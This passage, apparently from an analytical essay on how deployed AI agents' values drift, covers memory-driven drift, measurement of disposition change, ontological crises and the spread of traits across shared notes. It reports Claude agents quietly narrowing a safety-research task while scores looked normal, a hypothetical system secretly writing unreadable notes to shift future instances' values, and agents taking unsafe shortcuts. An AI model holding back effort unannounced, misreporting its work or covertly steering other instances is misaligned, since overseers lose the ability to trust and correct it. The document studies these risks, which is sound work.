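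Changes to the surrounding software can also alter an agent's behaviour when neither its weights nor its memories change. One agent automatically reorganised its procedure for writing code so that it made three attempts at each task and then chose among them. Its refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the change had seemed harmless. The selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer, which was sometimes the more dangerous one. The fault arose from the combination of parts, so an engineer could not have measured it by testing the model alone.

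When Shao and colleagues told the agents to treat their memories as references and decide independently, the average rate of unsafe shortcuts fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The models therefore had some ability to resist the influence of their memories, but did not use it by default. Both sides can cite this result, since the ability came from training and an instruction prompted the models to use it.

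### Detecting a change in disposition

Most of these studies do not report how small a change they could have detected. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tries to make such measurements more reliable. The instrument has 30 questions on whether a model declines resources and powers that its task does not need, and 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. Another 35 questions are harmful requests.

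Each model answers every question twice. Nothing changes between the two samples, so the difference between them shows how much apparent drift is noise. Across 40 versions of the models, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the questions about unneeded resources. Kaplan uses this noise to calculate the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change the test would catch 80% of the time. It was about 3 points for a model that gave the desired answer nearly every time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving this minimum takes four times as many questions. By the same reasoning, telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

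To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often the models declined unneeded resources than the same models trained only on correct advice.

| Share of harmful advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
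|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | not tested | not tested | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |

Qwen seemed unaffected with reasoning on until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights had already drifted by 30 points when 75% of the advice was harmful, and measurements of the model's internal activity had shifted along with the drift. A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the change, so a researcher who tested Qwen only with reasoning on would have concluded that its original training had made it robust.

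Some of the differences in *Inherited Goal Drift* are harder to interpret because reasoning models generally resisted inherited drift better than standard ones. In one test, the researchers reversed the goal in an agent's instructions halfway through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the new goal with reasoning on but kept to the old one with reasoning off. Some of the resistance that looks like a product of training may therefore depend on a setting that an operator can change to save money.

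Kaplan also placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in Qwen's context, written as though Qwen had given the advice itself. Its answers about unneeded resources stayed within 1 point of those it gave after correct exchanges, and it gave no harmful medical advice. On 55 of 790 questions it reasoned until it ran out of space, which never happened after correct exchanges. Harmful material in the context therefore had hardly any effect, while fine-tuning on such material had a large one. But the comparison is uneven, because the fine-tuning used 60 times as many examples and Kaplan tested the context version only with reasoning on, the condition that hides drift.

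### Changes in values and changes in performance

Few of these results concern a system's values. Dongre and colleagues measured how closely models followed instructions and matched GPT-4.1's wording, and they distinguish losing context in this way from drift in a model's values. Arike and colleagues tested goals given in a prompt and say they did not investigate goals acquired in training. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, several agents named the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. This looks more like failing to carry out the goal than preferring another one.

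The biased memories used by Dabas and colleagues seem to have worked much like instructions. They shifted Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be, for example, impatient. The memory software often made this worse by removing a memory's personal context, so that a remark about someone's holiday habits reached the model as a general rule. The model may have been trying to please its user based on bad information, without any change in its own priorities.

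The work by Shao and colleagues and by Kaplan comes closer to studying values, because it covers refusing to cause harm, serving the customer's real interests and not seeking unneeded power. Neither shows a deployed system drifting in ordinary use, because Kaplan caused the drift deliberately and the 100-round experiment used a real model with simulated customers.

*Agent Drift* relies more heavily on simulation. Its 847 workflows modelled the behaviour of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and the simulation's settings determined which results counted as correct. In the simulation, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These numbers follow from assumptions about how agents behave, so they cannot test whether training or experience causes drift. They also mostly measure performance rather than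 values.

### Whether models or histories made more difference

Three of the experiments allow a rough comparison, in percentage points. The figures for Kaplan use the wholly harmful training and answers without reasoning.

| Experiment | Effect of the history on a single model | Largest gap between models after the same history |
|---|---|---|
| Dabas and colleagues, biased memories | 33 to 78 | 45 |
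| Shao and colleagues, rewarded shortcuts | Over 60 | Under 40 |
| Kaplan, harmful fine-tuning | 31 and 43 | 12 |

The second row assumes that the figure of over 60% applies to each model, not just their average. If so, experience mattered more than the choice of model in the last two experiments and about as much in the first. In the record-swapping test by Arike and colleagues, the model mattered more. These results don't give a general ratio between the two effects, because the researchers chose harsh histories and only a few models. Milder memories would lower the figures in the first column, and one highly resistant model would raise those in the second.

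Training is the natural explanation for why GPT-5.1 returned to its goal while Qwen3-235B, with an identical record, did not. It may also explain why coding agents that abandoned their instructions tended to move towards privacy and security. It does much less to explain the sudden collapse at round 60, or why the same Gemini model recovered in the hospital but not in the market.

The missing experiment would combine several models with several long histories from real work. Suppose five companies each use a different model for purchasing for three months, and an engineer then pairs each model with each company's notes, making 25 combinations. She could run the same-question test on each combination, with reasoning on and off. To detect a change of 5 points in models as variable as Kaplan's, she would need roughly 50 to 140 separate questions. If one model split orders whichever notes it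 read, its training would be the better explanation. If all five models split orders after reading one company's notes, that company would have reason to look first at what happened in its purchasing office.

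## When learning changes what a value applies to

When Arike and colleagues measured drift in simulated fund managers, they knew the correct behavior in advance because each agent's instructions named its goal. A deployed system may learn something that makes the correct behavior unclear. Herd imagines an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest to people. After reflection, the agent concludes that "people" includes some kinds of animals or AI systems, and it stores that conclusion in its memory. The wording of its values stays the same, but it now applies them very differently.

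The purchasing assistant could change in this way too. Suppose its developer trained it not to harm people, and part of its job is to cancel software that the company no longer needs. This includes an AI agent that has scheduled deliveries for a year and whose memory would be erased if the subscription were cancelled. On release day, the assistant would have cancelled it without comment. By the third month, after exchanging hundreds of messages with the agent, the assistant records that a person is anything that remembers its past and makes plans, and that erasing a person's memory does harm. From then on it renews the subscription, and the company keeps paying for a program that nobody uses.

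The same-question test would detect this change, but the dispute is over whether the correct answer is still the same. Perhaps the assistant's value always covered anything that remembers and plans, and the assistant learned from experience that the delivery agent does both. Or perhaps training never settled what counted as a person, in which case the value had no definite content for new conditions to reveal.

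### Translating a goal into a new model of the world

De Blanc (2011) describes a general version of this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is its model of the world, including the states and objects it takes the world to contain. If a programmer defines the agent's goal in terms of these states and the agent then adopts a better model, the goal may have no clear meaning in the new model. This is an ontological crisis, and the agent cannot plan until the goal has a clear meaning again. For example, an agent may aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it needs a new way to decide which states of the room are good.

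Let U be the function that scores each state of the old model. A translation, φ, matches each state s of the new model with a state of the old one, so the agent can score s as U(φ(s)). (De Blanc allows φ to give a probability distribution over old states, in which case the score is an average.) But more than one φ may fit.

De Blanc's test case is an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor, which it models as having four cells. It then learns that the corridor has five. In the four-cell model, "stand at the right end" and "stand three steps from the left end" were the same goal. The table gives each goal's score for every cell.

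| Model and goal | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cells, right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Four cells, three steps from the left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Five cells, right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Five cells, three steps from the left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc thinks the right end is the most plausible answer, though he allows that the agent might conceivably stand one step short of it because the corridor is longer than expected. He then had a computer search for translations that would let each model simulate the other as closely as possible, both in where a move leads and in what the agent sees. The search found several local optima, solutions that no small adjustment improves. The best result from ten runs matched the new right end with the old one and split the new middle cell about equally between the two old middle cells.

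A rule for choosing translations can therefore settle the case, but the original goal did not include such a rule. De Blanc's criterion favours the right end partly because the agent's sensor gives the same reading there in both models. An engineer who had wanted the agent to stand a fixed distance from a door on the left would have preferred the other translation. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also considers defining goals by the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent could manipulate a signal that only stands in for it.

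The purchasing assistant has no explicit scoring function, so its values are probably less definite than those of the agent in de Blanc's corridor. "Do not harm a living human being" and "do not harm anything that remembers and plans" would have led to the same conduct towards every manager, clerk and printer it dealt with in training, but they differ for the delivery agent. The purchasing assistant's training text surely included arguments about whether machines can be persons, so it may have leaned towards one reading without holding it as a settled value.

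Some concepts do carry over safely from one model to another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Bob's hidden variable must account for everything the observations have in common. Alice can be sure that her variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's if Λ meets two conditions:

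- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

They also prove that Alice has no such guarantee unless both conditions hold. Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so each must be enough to determine Λ. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions when the observations are the detailed states of two separate portions of the gas. Each portion's state is enough to determine the temperature, and the two states are otherwise independent. The temperature goal in de Blanc's example might therefore survive a change of physics better than he feared, at least where the old and new physics make the same predictions.

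"Person" is a harder case. As long as everything that talked and planned also had a human body, either sign was enough to identify a person. This is roughly what redundancy requires. The delivery agent talks and plans but has no body, so it counts as a person by one sign and not by the other. Wentworth and Lorell's results also hold approximately when the conditions are nearly met, but the approximate guarantee limits uncertainty only on average. A concept could therefore translate well in almost every case and still fail in the rare new ones.

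Wentworth and Lorell's work gives some support to the initial-misalignment argument. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and that neural networks seem to represent many concepts that people recognise. They conclude that different minds largely converge on the same concepts in practice, although nobody has a general guarantee of this. If so, training may give many values a more definite content than the corridor suggests.

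### Discovery, choice and corruption

There are at least three ways to describe what happened when the assistant wrote its note about persons. It may have discovered what its trained value had covered all along. It may have made a choice that training had left open. Or something irrelevant to whether the delivery agent was a person may have corrupted its value.

A second essay, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (Herd, 2025), makes the clearest case that a system can discover a misalignment it already had. Herd imagines SuperClaude, an assistant that behaves very well and has no hidden plan. When it finishes a task, it asks why it was doing it, and finds that the task served a larger one, which served the user's request. It may then ask why it follows users' requests at all, or how its values would apply if it ran the world. These situations are far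 outside its training, so thinking about them can expose a misgeneralized goal, much as testing it on new inputs would. SuperClaude might conclude, for instance, that harmlessness outranks its other values and requires forcing people to be safe. According to Herd, such a misalignment could be hidden from the system itself until it is almost capable enough to be dangerous.

This is close to what step 4 of the initial-misalignment argument requires. But in his second essay, Herd also gives reasons to doubt that there is always something to discover. He uses "top-level goals" mainly to mean whatever the agent decides to think of as such, and he leaves open how far there is a deeper truth about them. He thinks any goal in a neural network is somewhat ambiguous, because the meaning of the network's representations varies with context. He adds that closer inspection might change only the details,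 without leading to entirely new interpretations.

Herd suggests judging the danger by listing the plausible goals that would produce a model's observed behaviour and asking whether the intended goal is likelier than all the others combined. His own rough count worries him. If he is right, developers have a serious problem, but not necessarily the one step 4 describes. When several goals fit everything a model has done, its behaviour gives no grounds for saying it held one rather than another. The weights might favour one, but showing this would require evidence other than behaviour.

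A reader of the essay objected that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it. People can ask whether they want to be thirsty, but they cannot decide to stop being thirsty. The reader thought that training had made following instructions too deep a habit for language models to argue themselves out of, but accepted that a model might creatively misinterpret its instructions. The objection is reasonable against the idea that an agent will simply discard its goal. It has less force for the purchasing assistant, which still has the goal of not harming people and has only changed its mind about whom that goal covers.

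The second description, choice, fits what Herd calls value crystallization. An agent that reflects on its values may make them more coherent, until further reflection no longer changes them. He says this could help or harm alignment, and that the end point might be "quite path dependent", or quite predictable if developers could describe the starting state well enough. His second essay compares the process to a liquid turning solid. At first the agent adopts whatever goal a user suggests. Then it realises that its goals compete for time and that it may later abandon some, so it has a reason to set priorities and make them last. When Herd led Claude Opus 4.1 through a long discussion of its goals, the model raised the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting them. This was a single, heavily prompted session, so it is weak evidence about what agents would do on their own.

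A simple model shows how a path-dependent end point differs from a predictable one. Suppose the assistant begins with one note favouring the narrow reading of "person" and one favouring the broad reading. In each doubtful case, it picks a note at random, follows it and adds another like it. Over many cases, the proportion of notes favouring the broad reading settles in every copy, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 1. The first few picks strongly influence the result. If each copy later reviews its notes and makes the majority view a permanent rule, about half the copies will adopt each rule, despite identical training.

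Now suppose each copy starts with ten notes on each side, to represent firmer training. About 95% of copies will then settle between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. More starting notes would narrow the range further. If the assistant instead ignored its notes and took the broad reading 70% of the time, every copy would settle near 0.7. Training can therefore fix the end point to different degrees, and a value may be settled for some cases and open for others.

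Developers could look for this pattern in real systems by giving a hundred copies of a model the same facts about the delivery agent in different orders, letting each copy think and take notes, and then asking whether the agent is a person. An even split that depended on the order would suggest that training had left the question open. If nearly all the copies agreed, the discovery account would be more plausible, though they might agree only because they share a weakness, such as giving in to anyone who repeats a claim often enough.

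That possibility leads to the third account. Suppose the vendor of the delivery agent programs it to mention a fear of deletion whenever its renewal date approaches. The assistant writes the same note as before, but this time because of a sales tactic. The memory software could have the same effect by accident if it shortened "the delivery agent claims to be a person" to "the delivery agent is a person". In both cases, the change is a corruption because of how the note came about, and an engineer could not tell this from the note's wording. The note's conclusion might still be true, even though it was reached for a bad reason.

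| Account | What the trained value covered at release | Does the case support step 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | It already covered the delivery agent | Yes, if the broad reading is a mistake |
| Choice | It left the question open | No, unless an open question counts as a fault |
| Corruption | It excluded the delivery agent or left the question open | No, unless being open to such influence counts as misalignment |

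If an open question about how a value applies counts as a fault, every system is misaligned, because no developer can settle all such questions in advance. The assistant's second-order disposition to reach its conclusion does not help distinguish the three accounts, because all of them include it.

### Three standards for an acceptable revision

Nobody would want a system that could never improve its understanding of its own values. Herd compares his agent to a child who realises that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. He also mentions a child who learns that lying can help them get what they want. Both children act differently after learning a fact, but most parents would worry much more about the second.

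Researchers have considered a similar question about changes in people. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), an abstract for a philosophy workshop, argues that some changes in human values are legitimate and others are not. AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal treatment. In their model, a person's evaluation of each step depends on their state of mind at the time, θ, which can change and which an AI system can influence. Someone who wants to score a whole series of steps must choose whose evaluations to use:

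by the earlier self: Σ R(step t, θ₀)

by the later self: Σ R(step t, θ_H)

Here R is the evaluation of a step, θ₀ is the person's initial state of mind, and θ_H is their state of mind at the end. The two states of mind correspond to two possible standards for changes in an AI system's own values, although the paper is about human preferences.

Under the first standard, a revision is acceptable if the system would endorse it by its earlier values. This would rule out gradual drift in which each step seems small, but it can also preserve mistakes. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories, which make him want more of them. If he already believes them at the start, a system that serves his initial preferences will keep him a believer, and will convert him back if he stops believing. Likewise, an assistant that judged every revision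 by the values it had at release could never correct an error in those values.

A more generous version is based on what the system would endorse if it had its earlier values and all the relevant facts. The vegetarian child may well pass if they never wanted animals to suffer. But someone has to decide which facts are relevant, and if crystallization is path dependent, the order in which the system considers them may affect the answer. The purchasing assistant could endorse the broad reading of "person" after one fair presentation of the facts and reject it after another.

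Endorsement by the later values is useful because the later system has usually seen more. But a change can be endorsed just because it was thorough enough. In the third month, the original purchasing assistant would approve of having learned to split orders, because it now puts speed first. Carroll and colleagues say that scoring by the final self gives an AI system "carte blanche" to influence people. Even if the system has only one step, its best move is to turn Bob into a believer, because the believer will approve. Scoring each step by Bob's preferences at that moment does little better. The first exposure loses 100 points and each later one gains 100, so converting him is the better choice whenever there are more than two steps.

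The third standard is approval by human overseers. This fits the usual definition of alignment, which is based on developers' intentions, and it leaves the decision to someone other than the system whose values have changed. But overseers can approve only what they know about. The wiki entry *ontological crisis* warns that changes in a system's ontology could go undetected until something goes wrong, and a single line in the assistant's notes would be easy to miss. A system may also influence the people who judge it. Carroll and colleagues note that training on human ratings can reward a model for winning approval by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

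Overseers may also have no settled intention to apply. If the developer never considered whether an AI agent could be a person, it did not intend either reading, and asking its staff makes them choose one. The purchasing company and the delivery agent's vendor might choose differently, and so might the same staff ten years later. When developers had no intention about a question, any answer the system settles on is unintended and could count as drift, even if it is good.

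Requiring all the judges to agree would avoid the worst mistakes. Carroll and colleagues propose something like this for human preferences. They call an AI system's conduct unambiguously desirable if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. They compared eight standards, including this one, and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of how to weigh their past and future wishes.

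### Why the initial-misalignment argument cannot choose between them

Step 2 of the argument applies only if the result of a change is bad, so someone has to judge the result before applying the step. Revision alignment has the same gap, since it depends on what the developers intended. Neither provides a way to decide whether the delivery agent is a person, or whose opinion should count.

Without a standard, the argument's reasoning applies equally well to good changes. The vegetarian child had a disposition to give up meat on learning where it came from, just as the other child had a disposition to lie on learning that lying worked. If every bad change is initial misalignment revealed by new conditions, then every good change is initial alignment revealed in the same way. Someone who accepts both claims still has to find out which changes are good.

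Even a full record of the system's training, inputs and updates may not answer this question. Carroll and colleagues found that changing the story in Bob's case, while keeping the mathematics the same, could make the AI system's influence seem desirable. The formal structure alone may therefore not be enough to identify the right standard. Likewise, an engineer could have a complete record of how the purchasing assistant came to renew the subscription and still not know whether erasing the delivery agent's memory would have harmed anyone.

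## How a rare disposition can spread through a deployment

So far, the purchasing assistant has read only its own notes. But a company may run thousands of instances of one model, each a running copy with its own context, and these instances may share notes, code or training updates. What one instance writes can then change what others do. The initial-misalignment argument treats a deployed system as having one set of dispositions and one input history, so it leaves out how a habit could spread from a few instances to the rest.

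Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covers the company's August 2026 Risk Report on the dangers of its own models, which credits Claude with a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases. An instance of Claude that starts work on those codebases will often read code that earlier instances wrote.

### Memetic spread

A meme, in the word's original sense, is an idea or habit that people pass on by imitation. In 2025, Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* described a similar process in AI systems, in which long-term memory makes an initially rare disposition more common or more potent. This memory could be a store of text or numerical data that instances search, or the code and team chat they all read. It could also be online training, if the developer retrained the model every few days on recent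 code and conversations.

Some online training would be a poor channel for this. If training reinforces the answers people rate highly, then people decide what the model learns, and an instance has no intended way to pass knowledge on. Redwood thinks a system would already have to be gaming such training, and perhaps coordinating across instances, to use it as a memory.

Redwood's main example is a system that sometimes objects to how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. Usually it does something trivial about this, such as replacing meaningless filler text with something more pleasant. Occasionally it writes a note, in a form people cannot read, to make future instances care more about the issue. It does this secretly because it expects the developer to object to the cost. Eventually, a passing complaint could become a long-term value strong enough to motivate taking power over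 the developer. (Redwood notes that the system's motives might be justifiable.)

A rare disposition could spread gradually or suddenly, and the system might not intend it. Redwood expects that developers may prevent much of the unintentional spread, because instances that accidentally misused their memory would cause problems that people noticed. Redwood is more worried about intentional spread, because the instances would try to get around the developer's attempts to stop them.

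Tests before release could easily miss the danger, because the disposition may be absent or very rare then, and the memory that would make it common does not exist yet. In a real deployment, that memory forms through a long process in which instances keep some notes, drop others and write new ones in response to what they have read. A developer could fill a test memory with as many invented notes, but those notes would not have gone through this process. Redwood doubts that a developer could reproduce the process in an audit, because the deployment would be far larger than anything the audit's budget would allow.

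Redwood called the risk speculative. It knew of no clear, concrete example in 2025 and was unsure what kind of memory the values would spread through.

### When a trait spreads and when it dies out

A simple model shows how much the outcome can depend on the way instances share information. Suppose that 10,000 instances of the purchasing assistant share a store of notes, and that ten of them start with an unwanted trait, such as a habit of splitting orders. In each round, every instance that acquired the trait in the previous round passes it to R others on average. After n rounds, the number that have ever had it is

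10 × (1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ)

If R is 0.5, the original ten pass the trait to five others, those five pass it to two or three more, and the total never goes above 20. If R is 1.5, the ten pass it to 15, who pass it to 22 or 23, and after ten rounds the total is about 1,710. These calculations ignore saturation, which occurs because some recipients will already have the trait. If carriers reach other instances at random, accounting for saturation lowers the ten-round total to about 1,380, and the trait eventually reaches about 58% of the deployment.

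R is the product of three quantities:

R = w × c × p

Here w is the chance that a carrier writes a note conveying the trait, c is the number of instances that read the note, and p is the chance that a reader adopts the trait. The figures in the table are invented and ignore saturation.

| Case | w | c | p | R | Total after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few readers | 25% | 20 | 10% | 0.5 | 20 |
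| Many readers | 25% | 60 | 10% | 1.5 | 1,710 |
| Few readers, but carriers promote the trait | 75% | 20 | 10% | 1.5 | 1,710 |
| Many readers, but a model less ready to copy | 25% | 60 | 3% | 0.45 | 18 |

The first two rows describe the same trained model with the same rare trait. The only difference is that three times as many instances read each note in the second row. An office manager could make that change by merging several teams' notes into one store for convenience, without knowing the trait existed.

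Testing the model before release would not distinguish these two deployments. If each test run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing the trait, 1,000 runs will miss it about 37% of the time. Even if the testers find it, they will measure a rate of about 0.1% whether R later turns out to be 0.5 or 1.5.

Chance also affects whether the trait spreads, especially at the start. Suppose only one instance has the trait, and each carrier passes it to a random number of others, averaging 1.5 (following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for such counts). The trait then has about a 42% chance of dying out early, so two companies could install the same model with the same memory software and only one would ever have a problem.

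### Why long-term goals might spread best

Redwood's main reason for concern is that an instance with long-term goals has a reason to spread them. An instance that only wants to finish today's order gains nothing by changing what other instances want next month. But one that wants AI systems to be treated better over the coming years will achieve more if later instances share that aim, so it has a reason to leave notes that would persuade them. In the model, such notes raise w. Tripling w has the same effect in the table as tripling the number of readers.

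In a 2026 post on company risk reports, Redwood Research calls such goals "sticky" and compares their spread to deceptive alignment. Spreading during deployment may require less skill, because a model whose goal first arises then doesn't have to hide it in earlier tests, while a deceptively aligned system must avoid giving itself away in most of its training and testing. For example, a model might consider drastic ways of scoring well on a task only when the task is clearly real and the model has far more computing power and influence than it had in any test.

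Redwood concludes that a system which "genuinely starts out with largely benign motivations" can develop widespread dangerous ones during deployment. It considers this the most plausible way, in the near future, for a model to become consistently hostile to its developer's aims. But it thinks this is quite unlikely with current systems, because they are unreliable and bad at stealth and long-term planning. Anthropic gave a similar reason for not worrying about such spread with Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood largely agreed, but expects that better models will soon overcome these limitations. It also reports that one of its reviewers, Ryan Greenblatt, has sometimes seen milder versions of such spread while working with Claude.

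In its August 2026 Risk Report, as summarized in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic thinks it highly unlikely that a model would misbehave in deployment if the same kind of behaviour had never appeared in training. This is part of its case against severe misalignment across a wide range of inputs. Anthropic makes a parallel but weaker case against misalignment that only particular inputs bring out. In Redwood's account, however, shared memory can spread this input-specific misalignment across a wide range of inputs.

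The reasoning about long-term goals also has a gap, because a strong motive to write notes does not make readers believe them. A note that urges other instances to seek influence is easy to notice, and a well-trained model may nearly always reject it. With 20 readers, a w of 75% and a p of only 2%, R is 0.3 and the goal dies out. A shortcut that looks useful, such as "orders under the limit go through faster", gives its carriers no special reason to promote it, but readers may adopt it readily. With the same 20 readers, a w of 25% and a p of 40%, R is 2 and the shortcut spreads. The first unwanted traits to spread might therefore be working habits that look like good advice.

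Traits can also spread without any instance intending it, because later instances encounter whichever traits earlier ones happened to record and copy. Redwood cites an AI Safety Camp project, "Machines vs Memes", which treats this kind of selection as separate from both training and the trained model's pursuit of goals.

### The defender's reply

A defender of the initial-misalignment argument can answer that training produced both the rare trait and the readiness to copy it. A model trained differently might have had no instances that split orders, or might have ignored notes about splitting them. The last row of the table supports this, since reducing p from 10% to 3% stops the spread even with many readers. *Inherited Goal Drift* showed that real models also differ in how readily they copy such behavior.

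The reply is correct, and it fits the original ten carriers well. They had the trait without reading anyone else's notes, and Redwood's own scenario begins with a system that is already misaligned in some contexts. The reply fits the other 1,700 less well. Without the notes, they would have kept asking for signatures. Training gave them a general willingness to learn from their colleagues' notes, and the shared store exists so that they can do this.

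The reply also cannot explain why one deployment ends with 20 carriers and another with 1,710, because the trait and the readiness to copy it are the same in both. As with models A and B earlier, the causes combine by multiplication, so no share of the total is due to training alone.

Suppose also that training left a hundred quirks, each in ten instances. Most have an R below one and fade, while two or three have an R above one and come to dominate the deployment. Training explains why all hundred quirks existed, but to predict which ones would dominate, an engineer would also need to know what instances tend to write down, who reads it and what else is in the store.

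The defender's reply also depends on what "misaligned" applies to. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the definition that Anthropic adopted in August 2026, which treats misalignment as a property of "a specific computation performed by a model in a given context". Roughly, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would object to it. By this definition, an instance that has not yet read the notes and is asking for a signature in good faith is not performing a misaligned computation. When it reads them and starts to split orders, it is performing one, so the spread creates misalignment instead of revealing it. A defender who rejects this definition would need another that counts all 10,000 instances as misaligned when 9,990 of them are behaving well for good reasons.

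The carriers may not be misaligned either. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Nate Soares remarked that a system can cause a misaligned state without being misaligned by this definition, for instance by carelessly setting up a group of helper agents. Likewise, an honest but badly worded note could start a harmful habit in its readers.

### Grok's "MechaHitler" posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day, xAI said it was removing "inappropriate" posts (Burke, 2025, *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*).

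Musk said that day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, PolitiFact reported. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company's later, different account, which blamed an update to software that ran before the language model and was independent of it. The company said that deprecated code (code due for retirement) had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, for 16 hours, and that it had removed the code. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, Musk had also promoted an update a few days earlier that was meant to improve Grok's answers "significantly", so more than one thing had changed recently.

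Redwood Research interprets the episode as an accidental character trait spreading through the internet during a deployment. That interpretation is right only if Grok's own posts, or users' reactions to them, helped shape its later posts. xAI's explanation requires only that Grok read extremist posts by users and imitated them.

The timing and wording of the offensive posts could help show whether they came from a faulty update or spread through public posts. A faulty update affects every reply at once, so offensive posts should have jumped when it went live and then stayed at roughly the same level. If the behavior spread through public posts, there would have been a few offensive posts at first and more over time, and the name "MechaHitler" would have appeared mostly in replies where Grok had just read an earlier use of it. Checking this would require a record of what Grok read before each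 reply, which Redwood does not present with its example. Both explanations could be partly right. If the update made Grok read more posts or follow them more closely, it raised c or p, and Grok's own posts could then have kept the trait going.

Musk's explanation, that Grok was too eager to please, is the closest to the initial-misalignment argument, since training could have left that disposition in the model. It is compatible with the company's statement, because the update may have exposed Grok to posts that a less compliant model would have resisted. But if the statement is accurate, the update explains why the trouble began that day.

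The episode is weak evidence for Redwood's larger claim. Sixteen hours is a short time for a change in values, and according to xAI, the change depended on code that the company could remove. There is also no sign that Grok was trying to pass on a long-term goal.

### The shared notebook at Anthropic

The article *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report in which the route from one agent to the next is much clearer. Anthropic had asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned, as part of its research on preventing such attacks. The agents shared one notebook and submitted their datasets to an automated scoring system. Researchers seldom dealt with the agents directly and followed their progress mainly through the scores, datasets and summaries.

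One agent became uneasy because the task amounted to improving data to get past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It recorded the decision in the notebook, and later agents did the same. The scores still looked normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, read the notebook and found that the partial refusal had spread to several agents.

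Anthropic said that the incident did not breach its safety defences. The company was troubled that a model had held back effort on safety research without anyone noticing at first, and that this behaviour had spread from agent to agent. People discovered the refusal through the same notebook that had spread it. Anthropic also pointed out that such a problem would be much harder to trace if agents stopped writing down their reasons.

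In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". But according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to a series of recent cybersecurity incidents, so the new rating does not show how much weight it gave to the notebook.

Whether the agents' values were at fault is open to dispute. thezvi considers the case a failure of process, and perhaps of trust, rather than of alignment. New ways to make models misaligned could do a lot of harm in the wrong hands, so a developer might well want its model to hesitate before inventing them. On this view, Claude should have refused openly, and it needs to be free to do so. The silence is still a problem, because the researchers believed for three days that the agents were doing the whole task.

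The case therefore fits poorly with step 2 of the initial-misalignment argument. Many developers would choose a model that is reluctant to produce dangerous data, and many would choose one that is willing to build on a colleague's notes. Together, when nobody was reading the notebook, these traits produced a result that Anthropic did not want. A defender of the argument can fairly criticize the training for not also teaching the model to tell a person whenever it narrows a task, but that is a missing habit rather than an unwanted goal that new conditions revealed.

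The order of events suggests but doesn't prove transmission. All the agents ran on Claude and had the same task, so some of the later ones might have reached the same decision without reading about it. Anthropic could test this by giving fresh copies of the model the same task with an empty notebook. If one copy in 20 narrows the task on its own, and 15 in 20 do so after reading the first agent's note, then reading the note caused most of the refusals. If 15 in 20 do so with the notebook empty, the note mainly recorded a reluctance that most copies already had.

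## Who is answerable for a change after release

If an AI system injures someone after its behaviour has changed, a court may have to decide who pays. Under European product law, that has long depended partly on whether the defect was there when the maker released the product or arose later. Step 2 of the initial-misalignment argument is an answer to much the same question.

### The defence that a defect arose later

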